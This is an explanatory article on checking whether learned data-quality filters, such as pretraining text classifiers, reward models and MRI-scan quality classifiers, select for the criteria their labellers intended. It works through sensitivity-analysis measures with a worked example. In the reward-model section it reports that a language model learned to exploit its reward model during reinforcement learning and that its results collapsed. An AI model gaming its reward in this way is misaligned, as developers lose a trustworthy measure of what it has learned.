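# Checking whether a learned data-quality filter uses the criteria its labellers intended

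## What a learned quality filter is and what it means to validate one

A quality filter is a model that scores every item in a dataset and keeps those that score above a threshold. Developers of large language models use such filters to choose the web pages their models learn from, because web crawls contain a lot of badly formatted, repetitive or empty text. Researchers also use them to set aside unusable brain scans. The intended criterion is the property the designers want the filter to select for, such as educational value. Nobody knows how to write "educational" as a formula, so the filter learns from examples that a labeller, which can be a person or another model, has already judged.

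Anyone can read a hand-written rule, such as one that deletes every page under fifty words, and know what it removes. A filter learned from examples is harder to check because it reproduces a set of judgements, and usually several different features of a page would let it do so. It may have learned to detect educational value, or only the encyclopaedic tone that educational pages tend to have. Validating the filter means finding out which features it uses and whether the judgements were worth copying.

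### From labels to a filtered dataset

When applied to text, the technique is called classifier-based quality filtering. Developers use a trained classifier's scores to select text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. Developers have a small collection of documents they trust and a huge, mixed collection from the web. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content, with 384 numbers per document in the paper's experiments. A simple classifier is trained on equal numbers of documents from the two collections to tell them apart. It gives each document x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely x is to belong to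 the trusted collection. The developers then set a score threshold that keeps the top fraction k of the web documents and discard the rest.

If the classifier were perfect, its score would be

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where each p is the probability of meeting document x in that collection. A document therefore scores high when it is much more probable in the trusted collection than on the web at large. Being typical of the trusted collection isn't enough, and the word "quality" appears nowhere in the equation. Any regular difference between the two collections can raise or lower the score, whether it is accuracy or a habit of opening with a question.

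The labels can also be individual verdicts, as in the pipeline that the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers prompted a strong language model to judge whether each of several hundred thousand pages was worth keeping, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the verdicts. Removing duplicates and applying hand-written rules had already cut the English web text to about 14.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The classifier ranked this remaining text, most of which the strong model had not labelled, and the top 45 per cent, roughly 6.7 trillion tokens, went into the training pool.

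Using a smaller classifier saves computing time. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports that even a filter built on a modest language model needs about 6,000 GPU hours to process 15 trillion tokens. The team instead used fastText, a very light classifier that works from words and short word sequences, and did the same job in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 CPUs. They kept text that scored above the default threshold of 0.5.

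A single cut-off is the simplest way to use the scores, but there are others. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI sorted web pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages by score within each topic, and divided each ranking into twenty tiers. Pages in the better tiers appear several times in the training data. In one illustrative schedule, the bottom 40 per cent is dropped and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. Ranking within topics prevents scores that favour science, for example, from increasing the share of science in the training data, as a single cut across the whole web would. But repetition makes mistakes at the top of the ranking more harmful, because a page wrongly placed in the best tier enters the training data seven times under that schedule.

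### How common such filters are

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) calls learned quality filtering a cornerstone of prominent training datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, which are large public collections of filtered web text. It also lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the language models whose developers relied on the technique. Nait Saada and colleagues trace the technique back to GPT-3.

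*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens. Web text was the largest component, and Nvidia used a group of classifiers to sort it into quality tiers. The model's predecessor, described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), was trained on text sorted into the same tiers, with more weight given to the higher ones. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores documents separately for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes those that score low on any of the four. This step reduced the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

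Many teams use someone else's filter instead of training their own. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes most of its web text from Nemotron-CC, repeating the best tiers and leaving out the large medium-quality pools. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) relies on the same tiers. One family of classifiers thus selects training data for several unrelated models, and any shortcut in it affects all of them. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) runs ten public classifiers over a sample of the web. It uses "quality" to mean a document's usefulness in pretraining, as predicted by a classifier, and describes this as only a proxy for benchmark performance, not an intrinsic property of the document.

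However, a filter can't be assumed to help. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model reached a lower prediction error when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version of it. This happened only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough, so the result doesn't show that filtering is useless when compute is limited.

### Where the labels come from

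The labels fix what a filter can learn, and they come from five main sources.

- Expert ratings: specialists judge each item by a professional standard, as when people trained to read brain scans mark which ones are usable.
- Crowd ratings: many workers without special training answer the same question, for instance whether a comment is toxic, and the designers combine their answers.
- Membership of a reference corpus: every item in a collection such as Wikipedia counts as high quality, and nobody judges the items one by one.
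- Scores from a language model: a model rates each item against written instructions, as in Reflection's pipeline.
- Pairwise preferences: a person or a model sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one.

A reference corpus is an easy source of labels, but it can be a poor match for the intended criterion. The trusted examples for the Olmo 3 filter were instruction data, plain-language explanations from the ELI5 dataset and two sets of chatbot conversations, with ordinary web text as the contrast. A filter trained on those labels learns how closely a page resembles the trusted examples, which may or may not be what makes a page worth reading.

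The MiniCPM team argues that language-model scores can carry over the model's own biases, and that hand-picking examples depends on the curator's expertise and usually goes untested. It therefore tried out each candidate set of examples on a one-billion-parameter model whose training was nearly finished, and kept the sets that improved the model. Each trial took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training such a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. This method replaces opinion with measurement, but it also changes the criterion from "educational" to "raises these benchmark scores".

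### Reward models as filters

Developers mostly use pairwise preferences to train reward models, which learn to give responses numerical scores. A reward model is effectively a quality filter, because its scores determine what a language model learns from. Developers may generate many responses and train the language model only on those that score highly, which is literally filtering. Or they may use reinforcement learning, where the language model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

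The standard way to turn choices between pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance that the labeller prefers A, a one-point lead for A gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes that one number per response is enough to account for those choices. This is a real restriction, since people can like a response for its accuracy and dislike it for its tone. Reflection examined ratings on nine attributes, such as clarity and focus, and found a single dominant factor that correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Some reward models do not use the formula. Reflection's,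 for example, is a language model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly unfavourable to strongly favourable.

Reinforcement learning makes the consequences of a shortcut worse. A pretraining filter chooses among pages that mostly already exist, whereas in reinforcement learning the language model keeps producing new responses and training pushes it towards whatever scores well. Reflection's reward model tended to give longer responses higher scores, so the engineers subtracted a length penalty from the scores. In an early version of their training recipe, the language model's results on a separate set of comparisons peaked and then collapsed because it had learned to exploit the reward model.

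### Three places where the criterion can be lost

The intended criterion can be distorted at three steps, each of which needs its own check: when labellers apply it, when a classifier learns from their labels, and when the classifier filters the data.

Labeller bias is a systematic difference between a labeller's judgements and the intended criterion, and it remains even if the classifier copies the labels perfectly. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate 100 web pages for educational value, three people to a page, using the instructions that a language model had followed when it supplied such labels. On a scale from 0 to 5, the human scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The raters were master's students, and the researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores shifted most after a change of style, so the figure does not estimate the difference across the whole web. Still,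 this is the right kind of check. Other judges, preferably ones more likely to understand the criterion, rate the same items again, and the designers look for disagreements that tend to go in one direction. Collecting more labels from the original labeller would not reduce the bias.

A classifier trained on the labels may learn a shortcut feature, one that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't part of the criterion. Two checks apply here. Held-out agreement is how often the filter matches labels kept out of training. Sensitivity analysis measures how the filter's score changes when someone changes a chosen feature of the input.

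A classifier that has learned the intended criteria can still produce a poor dataset, because the result also depends on the threshold and on the data being filtered. Suppose one web page in twenty is good, and a classifier labels 90 per cent of good pages and 90 per cent of bad pages correctly. It is 90 per cent accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each. But out of 1,000 real pages, it keeps 45 of the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so about two thirds of the pages it keeps are bad.

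Filters can also make mistakes on new kinds of input. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages into English and scored them with its existing classifiers. After training had begun, the developers found that advertisements and everyday conversations were scoring highly. Before releasing the dataset, they filtered it again with a language model, which removed about 10.6 per cent of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark results in an internal test. The classifiers may have scored the pages highly because machine translation made the writing more polished, but that is a guess. The check for this step is reading samples of what the filter kept and removed, comparing the two by topic and source, and training a model on the filtered data.

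### What held-out agreement leaves open

Agreement with held-out labels is easy to compute and report, so people often treat it as full validation. It measures only how well the classifier reproduces the labels. The held-out labels come from the same labeller as the training labels, so agreement can't reveal a bias that both sets share. It also doesn't describe the composition of the data the filter keeps.

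It is incomplete evidence even for that one step. If educational pages in the training set are also neatly formatted, the held-out pages probably are too, and a filter that responds only to formatting will agree with the labels nearly as well as one that responds to content. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. Their classifier, trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic text but no French, separated trusted text from ordinary web text almost perfectly on held-out French documents. It may detect something like density of information, which is much the same in any language, or it may detect formatting habits that the trusted collections, which included Wikipedia text and instruction data, share across languages. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is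 right, and more agreement on the same kind of data would not settle it.

A harder test set helps somewhat. Reflection tested its classifiers on an ordinary held-out sample and on a small set of pages, such as well-written ones on taboo subjects, that its engineers had picked to expose particular failures. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

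| Classifier | Ordinary held-out sample | Hand-picked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection's final classifier | 0.949 | 0.913 |
| fastText, trained on the same labels | 0.850 | 0.746 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.664 | 0.517 |

All three do worse on the hand-picked pages, and the fastText version loses about three times as much as the final classifier, as one would expect if the lighter model relies more on features that usually accompany quality. However, the language-model judge labelled the ordinary sample, whereas the engineers chose the other pages for having an unambiguous label, so some of the drop may reflect the judge's own departures from those labels. A hand-picked set also catches only the failures that somebody thought to include. To learn whether a filter responds to formatting, one has to change the formatting, keep the content the same, and see whether the score changes.

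## How sensitivity analysis shows which features a filter uses

A sensitivity analysis can test any measurable feature of an item, such as a web page's length or number of headings. Several methods can measure how much the feature matters, and they can give very different results for the same filter because they address different questions.

An invented filter makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose experts rate web pages for clarity, which is the intended criterion. Call a page's clarity c and its length l, and put both on a standard scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Clear pages in this collection tend to be long, so the two have a correlation of 0.8. A classifier trained on the ratings ends up with the score

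s = 0.3c + 0.9l

This could happen because length is easy to detect in a text and clarity is hard. On natural pages the score still agrees well with the experts:

variance of s = 0.3² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.332

covariance of s and c = 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02

correlation of s and c = 1.02 / √1.332 = 0.88

Most of that agreement arises because clear pages tend to be long, with length contributing 0.72 of the 1.02. If the filter is applied to a collection where clarity and length vary independently, the last term of the variance disappears, leaving 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. Length then accounts for 0.81 of the variance, or 90 per cent, and the correlation with clarity drops to 0.3 / √0.90 = 0.32.

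### Measuring changes in the score

The simplest measure is the gradient, the slope of the score as one feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, describe the usual way to summarise it over a dataset:

G_j = average over items of (∂s/∂x_j)²

Here x_j is the feature, and squaring stops upward and downward slopes from cancelling out. In the example the slopes are 0.3 and 0.9 everywhere, so G is 0.09 for clarity and 0.81 for length. The gradient shows how the filter responds to small changes around real items, but it can miss the effects of large ones. Suppose a filter adds a bonus to every page over 1,000 words, and the collection contains only pages of about 300 or 3,000 words. The slope is zero at every page, although length decides which pages get the bonus. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch,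 2019) makes the same point about any model with a threshold far from the observed data.

Permutation importance captures larger changes. The auditor shuffles one feature across the dataset, so that each page gets the length of some other page, and measures how much worse the model performs:

P_j = average loss with feature j shuffled − average loss on the original data

Permutation importance measures how much the filter's performance depends on having the right value of a feature. Performance is measured by a loss, which can be any measure of error, such as the squared difference between a score and its label. If the auditor uses the filter's original scores as the labels, permutation importance is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 for clarity and 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 for length. The 2 appears because the original and shuffled values each contribute a variance of 1. Hooker and Mentch prove the same formula for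 any linear model fitted by least squares.

Shuffling the clarity values lowers the correlation between the filter's scores and the experts' ratings from 0.88 to 0.76, while shuffling the lengths lowers it to 0.32. The filter's agreement with the experts therefore depends more on length than on clarity, even though the filter is supposed to select for clarity.

Ablation with retraining removes a feature altogether, trains a new model without it, and compares the two:

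A_j = average loss of the model retrained without feature j − average loss of the original model

Ablation, which deletes a feature and retrains the classifier, shows whether a good filter needs the feature, but not whether the existing filter uses it. In the example, a classifier retrained on clarity alone could match the ratings exactly, with an average squared error of 0 compared with the original filter's 0.29. Ablation would therefore give length a negative importance, even though the filter in use relies on it heavily. In practice, the retrained classifier might also switch to a substitute for length, such as the number of paragraphs. Hooker and Mentch describe a variant that shuffles the feature before retraining instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of inputs the same and makes the two models easier to compare.

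### Dividing up the variance and the credit

The first-order Sobol index gives the share of the score's variance that one feature explains by itself. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define it as

S_j = Var(E[s | x_j]) / Var(s)

E[s | x_j] is the average score among items with a given value of feature j. If that average barely moves as the feature changes, the index is close to zero. There is also a total index, which measures the variance that remains when every feature except j is fixed:

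T_j = E[Var(s | all features except x_j)] / Var(s)

When clarity and length vary independently, both indices give 10 per cent for clarity and 90 per cent for length.

Shapley attribution applies to a single item and divides its score among its features. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way of sharing out what a team has earned. One adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the expected score changes as each is added:

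φ_j = average over all orders of [v(features before j, together with j) − v(features before j)]

Here v is the expected score when only the listed features are known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to calculate it. The interventional version fixes the known features and lets the others vary independently of them. The observational version fills in the unknown features with values typical of items that have the same known feature values.

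A page that is one unit above average in both clarity and length scores 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The interventional version attributes 0.3 to clarity and 0.9 to length, matching the weights in the formula. The observational version takes into account that clear pages tend to be long, so the expected score is 1.02 given only the page's clarity and 1.14 given only its length. Clarity therefore adds 1.02 if it comes first and 1.2 − 1.14 = 0.06 if it comes second, for an average of 0.54, and length gets the remaining 0.66. The interventional figures describe what the filter computes, while the observational figures also count part of length's effect as clarity's because the two usually occur together.

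### Measuring changes in the decision

A filter ultimately keeps an item or discards it, so one can also measure how often a feature changes that decision. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study an auditor who can submit inputs to a secret model but can't look inside it. They use what amount to counterfactual pairs, two versions of an item that differ in one feature only, and call a pair responsive if the model makes different decisions about the two. Their score is

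R_j = probability that a randomly drawn pair differing only in feature j is responsive

If any pair is responsive, the model is sensitive to the feature. For the invented filter, suppose the threshold is the average score and the two features are independent and follow bell curves. Giving a page a new random length then changes the decision 47 per cent of the time, and a new random clarity changes it 14 per cent of the time. These figures depend on the threshold. If only the top 5 per cent of pages pass, the figure for length drops to about 9 per cent, because most pages fail at both the old and the new length. The formula for the score hasn't changed, so an auditor should compare two filters when they pass similar shares of pages.

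Yadav and colleagues also prove that feature sensitivity is testable. They call a property testable if any two models that make the same decision on every possible input must have the same score for that property. If one such model makes different decisions about a pair of inputs, so does the other. The same pairs are therefore responsive for both models, and R_j is equal. An auditor can thus learn whether a filter uses a feature by submitting inputs, without seeing the filter's code or training data.

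However, the theorem requires agreement on every possible input, while held-out tests measure agreement only on natural ones. Two filters could agree on every existing page but disagree on long, confusing pages that nobody has written yet.

The auditor can estimate how many inputs are needed, although the theorem sets no limit on the number. If a fraction ε of pairs is responsive, the chance that n random pairs contain none of them is (1 − ε)^n. Keeping that chance below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε pairs. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a feature that matters in 1 per cent of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs.

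Explanations of individual decisions can reduce the number of queries needed to check whether a model uses a feature. Yadav and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts items through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict people's income. Only 3 of its 188 nodes used gender, and random testing took an average of 248 queries to detect that the tree used it. This fell to 11 when the model's owner also revealed the path behind each decision. For a linear filter like the invented example, a single explanation is enough if it gives the nearest input with the opposite decision. The difference between the two inputs is proportional to the weights, so in the example the two pages would differ three times as much in length as in clarity.

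### Correlated features

In natural data, useful features tend to be correlated, which makes several measures hard to interpret. The table gives the shares of the invented filter's variance, first with the features independent and then with their natural correlation of 0.8. Shapley effects apply the same averaging over orders to shares of variance instead of to a single score.

| Measure | Clarity, independent | Length, independent | Clarity, correlated | Length, correlated |
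|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 10% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| Total Sobol index | 10% | 90% | 2% | 22% |
| Shapley effect | 10% | 90% | 40% | 60% |

When the features are correlated, the first-order indices add up to 176 per cent, because each includes all the variance a feature can predict, even what it predicts through the other feature. The total indices add up to only 24 per cent, because each includes only the variance the other feature can't account for. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns against reading either set as percentages of the variance. Shapley effects always add up to 100 per cent, but here they make clarity look four times as influential as it is when the features vary independently, even though the formula for the score is the same.

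Regression on natural data estimates how scores vary with each feature without altering any items. If clarity and length almost always vary together, their effects are hard to separate because few items differ in one but not the other.

Shuffling breaks the link between features, but it can overstate the importance of correlated ones. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known weights. Five had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When the researchers fitted random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model gave the correct ranking. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature correlated with a relevant one can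 keep a non-zero permutation importance however large the test set is.

### Inputs unlike any real item

Hooker and Mentch trace the problem to extrapolation. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that were absent from the training data, and a flexible model's output on them is close to arbitrary. In their example, shuffling pregnancy status in a medical dataset produces pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

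Shapley values can have the same flaw. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices, on a scale where the average house was worth about 22.5. One house was worth 8.8, and the model predicted 6.0. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, attributed 448 points of that prediction to the property tax rate. It calculated this by evaluating the model on artificial versions of the house, one of which had a predicted price of about −1,000.

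The usual remedy is conditional permutation, which replaces a feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. For example, a short, confusing page might get the length of another confusing page. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by predicting each feature from the rest and shuffling only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. In the housing model, this reduced the importance of a zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72, so nearly all of its apparent importance had come from houses with unrealistic combinations of features.

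But conditional permutation can also make a real shortcut look harmless. In the invented example, it lowers the importance of length from 1.62 to 0.58 because clarity already predicts much of a page's length, so shuffling changes length less. If the correlation between length and clarity were 0.99, the importance would fall to 0.03, even though the filter would still multiply length by 0.9. A low value could therefore mean that the filter ignores length, or that length in this collection seldom differs much from what clarity predicts.

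Researchers disagree about which approach is better in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts the dispute over Shapley values. One side recommends the interventional version for almost everything because the observational version confuses association with causation. The other side objects that the interventional version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it people's body mass index, and the observational version still credited the index because it correlates with features the model did use. When they reset loan applicants' highest-ranked features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. But the observational ranking found more of the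 right genes in a search for genes that affect a drug's action, where the model was only a tool for learning about biology.

An audit of a filter is closer to the loan case, since the filter itself is being studied. The interventional approach suits it better, provided the altered inputs are realistic. For text, that usually means rewriting a passage so that one feature changes but a person might still plausibly have written it. Whether an input is realistic also depends on where the filter will be used. Nvidia's machine-translated pages, for example, may have combined features in ways that were rare in its classifiers' training data.

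### Features that act together

Most of these measures change one feature at a time and can miss effects that depend on several. Suppose a filter's score is clarity multiplied by length, where the two features are independent and each is measured relative to its average. Among pages of any given clarity, positive and negative lengths cancel out and the average score is zero. The same is true among pages of any given length. Both first-order Sobol indices are therefore zero, although the two features together determine the score completely. The total indices, which include interactions, are both 100 per cent. When features are independent, a large gap between a feature's first-order and total indices shows that its effect depends on other features.

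Redundant features are a more likely problem. A filter might give a bonus to any page with a reference list or a table of contents, and nothing extra for having both. If most of these pages have both, removing either one leaves their scores unchanged, and an auditor who tests the features separately will conclude that the filter ignores them. The auditor would have to remove both to see the scores drop.

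According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model. But the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations.

Koyamada and colleagues search directly for influential combinations of inputs. They calculate the direction in which a small change to several inputs at once moves the output most, then the next most influential direction, and so on. In a neural network that recognised simplified digits, the third direction for the numeral 9 was strongest along the top edge, which distinguishes a 9 from a 4. Because this method relies on gradients, it too can miss distant thresholds.

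Shapley effects alone can't show whether an even split between clarity and length comes from an interaction or a correlation. Each feature's Shapley effect is 50 per cent for the filter that multiplies clarity by length. For the original filter, each also approaches 50 per cent as the correlation between the two features approaches 1.

### Features nobody thought to test

All of these measures need a list of features. Yadav and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a lung cancer model relies on pen marks on X-rays. Testing that suspicion is fairly simple, but nobody will test for the pen marks unless someone has noticed them.

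General-purpose explanations of a model's decisions can fail to reveal such features. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of explanation, one of which credits each decision to parts of the input, on models deliberately trained to rely on planted artefacts. None was effective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, like a blurred background. The methods that credit parts of the input could also wrongly suggest that a model used the artefact. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score explanation methods on this task and suggests, more optimistically, that some of them may work.

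Another option is to examine the model's internal features. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spuriosity Rankings* with a neural network that classifies images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five features that contributed most to recognising it. They then showed people the images that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, so nobody had to guess the features in advance. The same approach suggested that a hair-colour classifier for a well-known set of celebrity photographs associated brown skin with brown hair. The researchers believe they were the first to report this, although others had long used the dataset to study gender as a shortcut. The method still depends on people recognising what the highlighted areas have in common, which is probably harder for writing style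 than for a visual feature such as water behind an otter.

### Accuracy that hides a change in decisions

An auditor who changes the right feature may still miss the effect by looking only at overall accuracy. Gleicher, Barve and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Boxer*, a paper about software for comparing classifiers, based on 554 English plays from 1470 to 1660. They kept a fifth of the plays for testing and trained a classifier on the rest to sort plays into comedies, histories, tragedies and tragicomedies using five linguistic features. For each feature, they then made two altered copies of the test set, one with that feature slightly increased and one with it slightly decreased.

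Altering a feature that measured negativity made the classifier much less accurate, while altering PersonProperty or DirectAddress left its accuracy about the same. The standard conclusion would be that the classifier is sensitive to the negativity feature but not to the other two.

Gleicher and colleagues then checked which plays the classifier got wrong. Altering DirectAddress left the misclassified plays largely the same. When PersonProperty was altered, the classifier correctly classified about 20 per cent of the plays it had originally got wrong. Its overall accuracy barely changed, so it must have made about as many new mistakes on other plays. The classifier was therefore sensitive to PersonProperty, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The test set contained only about 110 plays, so the 20 per cent may represent just a few of them, but the same cancellation could happen in a dataset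 of any size.

For a quality filter, the equivalent mistake is to check only how much data it keeps. A filter could keep 45 per cent of a collection before and after a formatting change, but keep quite different pages each time. Counting how many items switch from kept to rejected, and how many switch from rejected to kept, avoids the problem. The responsive-pair score does this automatically because it compares each item with its own altered version.

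### Use and intention

Sensitivity analysis shows which features a filter uses, but no measurement of the filter can show whether its designers intended it to use them. The 90 per cent figure for length indicates a problem only because the experts were judging clarity. If they had been looking for thorough treatments of a subject, they might have wanted length to count, though every number in the example would be the same.

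Two teams could build filters that give identical outputs on every possible input, even though one team wanted length to matter and the other did not. Both filters would be equally sensitive to length, but only the first team's would be using it as intended. Intended use is therefore not a testable property in Yadav and colleagues' sense, and submitting more inputs would not help. Somebody has to compare the results with the labelling instructions or ask the people who wrote them.

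Wang and colleagues built this judgement into their method. People reviewed 5,000 combinations of class and internal feature and classed 630 as spurious, meaning that the feature was not part of the object in the photograph. For example, they accepted a feature that responded to flowers as a proper basis for recognising a daisy, but rejected it for a monarch butterfly, which often sits on flowers. Quality filters will produce less clear-cut cases, because a feature can be partly legitimate. A page of ten words can't explain much, so a filter for clear explanations might reasonably give some weight to length, and its designers would have to decide how much weight is too much.

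## Brain-scan filters trained on expert ratings

Brain scans are the clearest case, because experts rate each one as usable or not. Researchers use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans to measure features such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If a person moves in the scanner, the image blurs and the measuring software may draw the edge of the cortex in the wrong place. The intended criterion, that the scan be clear enough to measure, is therefore fairly concrete. The brain's anatomy should not affect the rating, because a scanner can capture an unusual brain clearly and studies of disease need unusual brains.

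### What experts look for

Head movement leaves ripples or bands across the image. Eye movements and pulsing blood vessels can spread signal into other parts of the image. Some scans contain a ghost, a faint displaced copy of the head. Raters also reject scans with too much noise or too little contrast between the grey matter of the cortex and the white matter beneath it.

Esteban, Birman and colleagues (2017), in *MRIQC*, turned such judgements into a filter that researchers still use and test. Two experts rated 1,102 scans from 17 sites, all from ABIDE, a public collection of scans of autistic people and controls. Each expert watched a looping animation of about 20 seconds that moved through the brain from front to back, then chose "accept", "doubtful" or "exclude". Both experts rated the same 100 scans, so the team could measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

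κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. The two experts' kappa was 0.39 on the three labels. It rose to 0.51 when "doubtful" was merged with "accept", as the team did before training the classifier. The experts' disagreement roughly limits what held-out agreement can show, since a classifier that copied one expert perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

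Esteban and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to vague instructions, which asked the raters to rely on their experience. They also point out that the display may have biased the ratings. To help the raters, the animations showed cortex boundaries drawn by FreeSurfer, a program that measures the cortex. A rater might mark down a clear scan because FreeSurfer had outlined it badly. Both experts saw the same outlines, so comparing their ratings would not reveal this bias.

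### What the classifier receives

The classifier never gets the image itself. The MRIQC software reduces each scan to 64 numbers, including these:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Strength of the signal relative to random variation |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | How clearly grey and white matter differ |
| Entropy focus criterion | Ghosting and blurring from head movement |
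| QI1 | Amount of stray signal in the air around the head |
| QI2 | How well the rest of that air fits a model of pure noise |
| Tissue volume fractions | Shares of grey matter, white matter and fluid |
| Template overlap | How closely the tissues match a map of a standard brain |

The air matters because much of the stray signal from an artefact spreads into the background, where no anatomy obscures it. The last two features are more ambiguous. A bad scan can make software misjudge the boundaries between tissues, so an odd tissue fraction is some evidence of poor quality. But it may also come from an old or diseased brain, so a filter could use these features as a shortcut.

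Scanners differ so much that the 64 features cluster by site. A classifier could therefore learn which sites produce bad scans instead of what a bad scan looks like. To prevent this, the team rescaled each feature within its site. They also trained a second model to predict the site, deleted the feature that helped it most, and repeated the process. This removed 14 features and left 50.

The final classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Esteban and colleagues ranked its features by how much each helped the trees separate accepted scans from excluded ones. QI2 ranked first, followed by statistics of the background and the white matter. This is reassuring because QI2 describes the air around the head rather than the brain. However, the ranking covers the training scans as a whole, and a low-ranked feature could still determine whether scans of a few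 unusual brains are accepted.

### Scans from an unfamiliar site

The usual way to test such a classifier is to hold out a random tenth of the scans, train on the rest, and repeat until every scan has been held out once. This gave an accuracy of 84 per cent in one of the team's trials, but scans from every site were in both the training and test portions. On 265 scans from two scanners outside ABIDE, the same kind of model reached only 76 per cent. Holding out one whole ABIDE site at a time gave almost exactly this lower figure. Held-out accuracy was a good guide to accuracy on new scanners only when the held-out scans also came from sites missing from the training data.

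The final model also scored 76 per cent on the new scans, whereas accepting every scan would have scored 72 per cent. It caught only 21 of the 75 scans that the expert had excluded, and wrongly rejected 10 of the other 190. Filtering would have lowered the share of bad scans from 28 per cent to 23 per cent. About 18 per cent of the new scans contained a ghosting artefact. Accuracy rose to 87 per cent without those scans, though the model still missed more than half of the bad ones. A sensitivity analysis on the training scans would not have revealed the problem with ghosting, because none of those scans had the artefact.

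### From 200 expert ratings to a whole dataset

Experts can't rate every scan in a large study. Richie-Halford, Cieslak and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis-ready and quality controlled resource for pediatric brain white-matter research*, tried to extend a small number of expert ratings to more scans with help from volunteers. Their dataset, HBN-POD2, contains diffusion scans of 2,134 people aged 5 to 21 from the New York area. Diffusion scans measure the movement of water to map white-matter fibres.

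Six experts, all co-authors of the paper, watched a tutorial video and then rated the same 200 participants on a scale from "definitely fail" to "definitely pass". The average kappa between pairs was 0.65, and no pair fell below 0.52. This version of kappa gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones, so these values are only loosely comparable with those for MRIQC's raters. The average of all six ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.93, but averaging doesn't remove any preference that all six share.

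The 374 volunteers gave 587,778 pass-or-fail ratings covering 1,653 participants. They were more lenient than the experts and saw only coloured slices of each brain, whereas the experts could inspect the full scan and a plot of the person's movement. The team therefore trained a set of decision trees to predict the experts' verdicts from the volunteers' ratings and 31 automated measurements. This in effect gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the experts. The team then trained a neural network to reproduce the trees' predictions from images alone, so that it could score future scans without volunteer ratings.

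| What the model received | AUC against expert verdicts |
|---|---|
| Volunteer ratings | 0.84 |
| Automated measurements | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.96 |
| Images (the neural network) | 0.947 |

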